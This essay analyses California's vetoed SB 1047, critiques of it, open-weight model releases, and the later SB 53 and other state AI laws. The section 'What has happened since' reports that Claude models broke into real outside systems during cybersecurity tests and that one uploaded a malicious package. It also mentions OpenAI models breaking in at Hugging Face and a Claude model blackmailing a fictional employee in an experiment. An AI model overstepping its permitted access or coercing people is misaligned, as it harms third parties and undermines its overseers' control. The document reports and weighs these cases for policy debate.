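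In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a submission on an early draft, Howard warned that only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would be able to create general-purpose models. The $100 million minimum in the final text addresses much of this concern. The remaining risk to start-ups was indirect. They might have lost access to Meta's next free model and had to pay for a closed competitor or turn to Chinese models. Howard noted in June 2024 that open models from Alibaba and DeepSeek were already generally stronger than Meta's Llama 3 70B.

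### Who publishes open weights now

By 2026 Chinese companies had taken the lead in open models. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall, behind closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The same report cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the previous year. In November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model yet.

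People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) explains that companies that give away their models' weights can still make money by charging for running the models in the cloud, for agent platforms and for fine-tuning. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and present openness as a benefit to poorer countries, so they are better sources for what was released than for why it was released.

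Meta has been less consistent. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also expected Meta to benefit from outside improvements, as it had with its published data-center designs. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in early September 2026 the company would not say whether it would publish the weights of its new model, Muse Spark 1.3.

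Six weeks later Meta released another version, described in its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met its internal risk thresholds, according to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026). Meta kept the more capable Muse Wonder closed, as Jiemian News' *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源* (2026) reported.

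None of this can show what SB 1047 would have done. Meta held back its best model without the bill, so doing the same under the bill would not have proved that liability was the cause. Meta's releases under SB 53 do not show that SB 1047 would have been harmless either, because SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and does not require developers to take reasonable care over other people's modifications. California would also have struggled to enforce penalties against a company in Beijing with few assets in the state.

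Muse Spark Open might not even have been a covered model. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Meta would therefore have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. For comparison, People's Daily gives a figure of 36 trillion tokens for Sea-Lion V4, a Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, would add to Meta's total number of operations, but perhaps not enough to cross the threshold.

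## The charge of doom-driven lawmaking and the response to the veto

### Newsom's reasons and Techdirt's reaction

Newsom's reasons for the veto differed from those Miers had urged on him. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover, and did not mention open models or reasonable care. He wrote that covering only the most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

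Techdirt welcomed the veto but criticized Newsom's explanation. It responded to his point about small models with "I… don't think that was the main problem of the bill, dude." Techdirt thought the bill aimed at the wrong things and ignored how innovation works, and that Newsom should have said so instead of trying to sound tough on AI. It did not argue that small models were harmless.

Supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom either. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that Newsom had warned weeks earlier of a "chilling effect" on small companies and was now rejecting the bill for leaving them alone. Mowshowitz suspected, without direct evidence, that Newsom was worried about the industry, had given in to lobbying or was thinking of a run for president.

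Newsom was right that the bill could not cover small models, since no agency could have lowered the $100 million threshold. But the veto did not protect the public from them either. He also wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. That is true only in that a developer would have needed a protocol and an audit even for a model that only answered customer complaints. As thezvi replied, the bill addressed whether a model was safe to release and did not restrict particular functions.

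Techdirt agreed with Newsom that rules for such a new technology must be adaptable. SB 1047 was more adaptable than this suggests. It would have required developers to review their protocols every year, and its standard of care would have risen as industry practice improved. Miers had objected to that changing standard. Legislators can't fully satisfy both complaints, because the more a rule adapts, the harder it is for a company to know in advance what the rule requires.

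Share prices are a rough measure of how much the bill threatened the industry. On 17 September 2024, after Newsom's "chilling effect" remarks, the chance of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. According to thezvi, the share prices of companies such as Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, barely moved that day or on the first trading day after the veto. Investors therefore probably did not expect the bill to cripple AI development. The prices are little evidence of the bill's threat to start-ups, which have no publicly traded shares.

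### Overcorrecting for social media

Techdirt also had a theory about why lawmakers liked such bills. It argued that many people believe social media is bad and that governments missed their chance to regulate it. To avoid repeating the mistake with AI, they overcorrect and regulate it aggressively. Techdirt considered every step of this reasoning wrong, including the belief that social media is bad. It attributed this thinking to a "moral panic" in which people blame a new technology for society's serious problems because that is easier than fixing them.

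The article does not name a lawmaker who reasoned this way. The findings in the bill's final text mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not social media. Techdirt's theory better fits some other AI bills that Newsom signed that month, such as AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Wiener did compare SB 1047 to California's earlier laws on data privacy and net neutrality, so he saw it as part of a longer effort to regulate technology. Whether he was overcorrecting depends on how dangerous AI is.

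Techdirt wrote that SB 1047 "assumed that fairy tales and moral panics were legitimate concerns". It did not say which fears it meant, but in 2023 its article *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking* had compared the idea of an AI that escapes control and destroys the world to science fiction. Techdirt gave the people issuing these warnings some credit for considering the consequences of their technology. But it argued that they were distracting attention from present harms, such as opaque algorithms that lengthen criminal sentences, and encouraging rules that would hand AI to a few "trustworthy" companies.

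Much of SB 1047 did not depend on the scenario Techdirt was mocking, in which a model has plans of its own. Someone could use a capable model without such plans to make a chemical weapon or attack a power grid. Only the part of the bill about models acting with limited human oversight comes close to that scenario, and even that part covered an unsupervised program that recklessly caused enough damage.

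### Weiss-Blatt on the money behind the bill

In her year-end article for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt argued that billionaires linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had paid for a network of groups that spread fear of human extinction. She wrote that "doomers" frighten people, the fear builds support for strict laws, and those who listened regret it.

She put the movement's funding at $1.6 billion. About $780 million of that came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and $665 million from a cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. These sums paid for work across a whole field over several years, including educational YouTube videos, so they do not measure spending on SB 1047.

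Weiss-Blatt's evidence about past proposals is more damaging. She reports that the Center for AI Safety once proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations. The ban would have covered Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and many people used without catastrophe. This is a good reason to doubt the center's judgment about the scale at which models become dangerous. However, SB 1047 set its threshold a thousand times higher and did not ban any model for its size alone.

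California does not fit the last step of Weiss-Blatt's pattern. For Europe, she could quote Gabriele Mazzini, the EU AI Act's lead author, who had come to think the law might have set the bar too high. In California, Newsom never signed the bill, and Wiener came back with another one. Weiss-Blatt wrote that the governor wanted "evidence-based, workable regulation". This fairly summarizes part of his message, but she left out his stated agreement with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

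Weiss-Blatt's account of the Center for AI Safety's role is accurate but incomplete. She wrote that its director, Dan Hendrycks, who had put the probability of doom at 80 percent, "collaborated" with Wiener to pass the bill. The center's lobbying arm was a sponsor, which in California means an outside group that helps develop and promote a bill. The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organization, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the public computing cluster. Weiss-Blatt mentions neither group, nor the changes that Anthropic obtained. Both groups later sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group. The California Legislature's analysis does not list the Center for AI Safety among that bill's sponsors.

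She also described the movement as "top-down" rather than grassroots. The public did support the bill once pollsters explained it. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, and Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, worked out neutral wording for a poll that found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against. But thezvi conceded that few voters had thought much about the subject, and Weiss-Blatt could reply that years of alarming publicity had shaped their answers.

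None of this settles whether the bill's premises were sound. People who expect extinction may exaggerate lesser dangers, and companies that stand to lose money may play them down, so both deserve scrutiny. But the only way to find out whether a particular model can help someone attack a power grid is to test it, and Hendrycks's pessimism isn't evidence either way.

### Support without a belief in extinction

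The computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported the bill shortly after finishing a two-year leave at OpenAI, which opposed it. He argued in *In Support of SB 1047* that people could agree with him without expecting human extinction. He thought the bill would hardly matter to someone who feared a sudden takeover by superintelligent machines, and compared it to tissue paper in front of a tank. In his view, it would do the most good if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond. Replying to skeptical readers, he gave the example of AI-written code that fails in a dam or a power station.

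He added that people who think AI cannot cause serious harm should not mind being liable for it, because liability matters only once harm occurs. But developers would have had to pay for protocols, tests and audits even if nothing ever went wrong, and the Attorney General could have sued over an imminent threat. One of Aaronson's readers argued that companies would all copy the same safety plan, because the best defense in court would be to have done what everyone else did, and that they would then all fail in the same way. The bill did encourage such copying to some extent, because it directed courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of similar companies.

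Another reader likened SB 1047 to regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in a crash. Governments could learn from early car accidents because each one killed only a few people. A single attack with an engineered virus might kill millions, and a company cannot recall a dangerous model once strangers have copied it. If lawmakers wait for proof of that kind of danger, they may not get it until the disaster happens.

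This argument sets no limit on how restrictive a law can be, and it would have supported the ban on models the size of Llama 2 as readily as SB 1047. It works best for precautions that do little harm if the fear proves mistaken and that produce evidence in the meantime, such as testing models and reporting incidents. It gives less support to SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, because that ban could have kept a useful model off the market over a danger that did not exist.

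### What has happened since

Much more evidence was available by the fall of 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

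These were not critical harms as SB 1047 defined them, because Anthropic reported nothing close to mass casualties or $500 million in damage. But the models' conduct closely resembled what the bill described in its clause on poorly supervised models. Together with the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier, the cases show that such conduct does happen, but not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. People had also assigned the models hacking tasks, so the cases are poor evidence that an AI will attack anyone of its own accord.

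Weiss-Blatt had not changed her mind by that spring. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, criticized a documentary for treating people who predict extinction as the equals of scientists such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. She also objected to its use of an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model blackmailed a fictional employee. She wrote that the researchers had gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result, so it was misleading to suggest that the model had come up with blackmail on its own. Her review appeared in April, before the summer's break-ins, and the same objection would not be enough to dismiss them. Anthropic intended those models to attack simulated targets, but it did not design the tests to make them break into real companies.

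*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, offers little support to either side. They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will adapt slowly, and that this slow adaptation will set the pace of AI's effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They call society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks.

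Techdirt had quoted Narayanan in its 2023 article as a critic of AI hype. Even then he considered the long-term concerns "valid", but he complained that people used them to divert attention from present harms. His 2026 position supports Techdirt's doubts about the more extreme predictions, but it is hard to reconcile with dismissing the dangers as fairy tales. It also suggests a criticism of SB 1047 that Techdirt did not make: the bill dealt almost entirely with controlling developers and did little to help hospitals or power companies withstand an attack.

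### SB 53 as the "something worse"

Techdirt had told readers to "brace for something worse", and it was right that a new version of SB 1047 would follow. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, described a "tumultuous year of negotiations" before the signing.

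Techdirt was wrong about "worse", at least by its own standards, because SB 53, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), drops or scales back most of the provisions that Miers had attacked.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | None; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
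| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None required; large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the incident raised the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly after death, injury or catastrophe; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the training run's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

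For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53. But the smaller penalty is easier to incur, because the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish a document or for breaking its own framework, even without any harm or imminent threat. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the "full shutdown" rule.

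A few of SB 53's provisions could reach small companies because the law has no $100 million cost threshold. If computing gets cheap enough, a small company could become a "frontier developer" and have to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. Miers's prediction about small firms therefore fits SB 53 better than SB 1047, the bill she was criticizing. The burden is light, though, and the penalties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

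SB 53 also gives more weight to the fear of runaway AI than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, but it leaves out one of the more ordinary dangers in the earlier bill, a human hacker who follows a model's instructions. If Techdirt objected to writing science fiction into law, that objection applies more strongly to SB 53.

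Lawmakers also got these ideas from people outside the groups Weiss-Blatt had criticized. After the veto, Newsom asked Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to help lead the state's work on AI safeguards. Weiss-Blatt had held up Li as the kind of expert people should listen to. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 53 sought to carry out the recommendations of the working group Newsom convened and was "much narrower than its predecessor". Even the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation praised the law for leaving room to experiment, in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

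Illinois has since gone further. In 2026 it enacted SB 315, which adds mandatory outside audits from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), an article by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one. So one of the SB 1047 provisions that Miers most disliked has become law, though not in California. Illinois is the exception so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had passed.

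### Rules about how people use AI

Mowshowitz also expected something worse, but of a different kind. He warned the bill's opponents that defeating a law about the most powerful models would lead to rules about particular uses of AI. Legislators would write a long and growing list of things an AI must or must not do, often in vague and absolute terms, and small companies would have to comply with all of it. He thought the result would resemble the EU's AI Act and do almost nothing about catastrophic risks. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* he wrote that the bill was probably the "most light touch" one its opponents would ever get.

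SB 53 disproved that last claim within a year. Although it is lighter than SB 1047, it is still a law about powerful models. Mowshowitz had allowed for this by listing several ways Newsom might change his mind.

His broader forecast has held up better. California and New York passed laws in 2025 regulating companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or partner. In 2026, 14 more states passed the same or similar laws, eight of them under full Republican control, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), written at the start of that year's legislative sessions, argued that most of the 1,000 or more state AI bills in 2025 had been harmless, but that many of the new ones would impose real obligations.

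The veto probably did not cause this. Newsom had signed several laws about particular uses of AI in the weeks before it, including one requiring health care providers to tell patients when AI had written a message about their care. Republican legislators in other states had little reason to care about a California bill on frontier models. Regulation of frontier models and regulation of particular uses have also grown at the same time, so SB 1047 would probably not have prevented the chatbot laws.

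### Techdirt on federal preemption

As state AI laws multiplied, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against those he considered excessive. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that the order also called for the administration to work with Congress on a national framework that would forbid conflicting state laws.

Techdirt had criticized California's AI bills, but it also objected to Trump's executive order against state AI laws. *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* argued that a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, because an executive order only tells federal employees how to do their jobs. It also accused the administration of extortion for threatening to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

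Techdirt was more amused by the order's legal strategy. Trump had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with trade between states. The site pointed out that if judges accepted that argument, they might also have to strike down state laws on social media and age verification, most of which it considers awful.

Techdirt did "mostly agree" that a single federal solution would be better than separate and perhaps conflicting rules from every state, but it didn't think the current Congress could do much competently. Wiener had given much the same reason for acting in California. SB 53 leaves room for Congress to take over. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state can let developers meet the law's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard.
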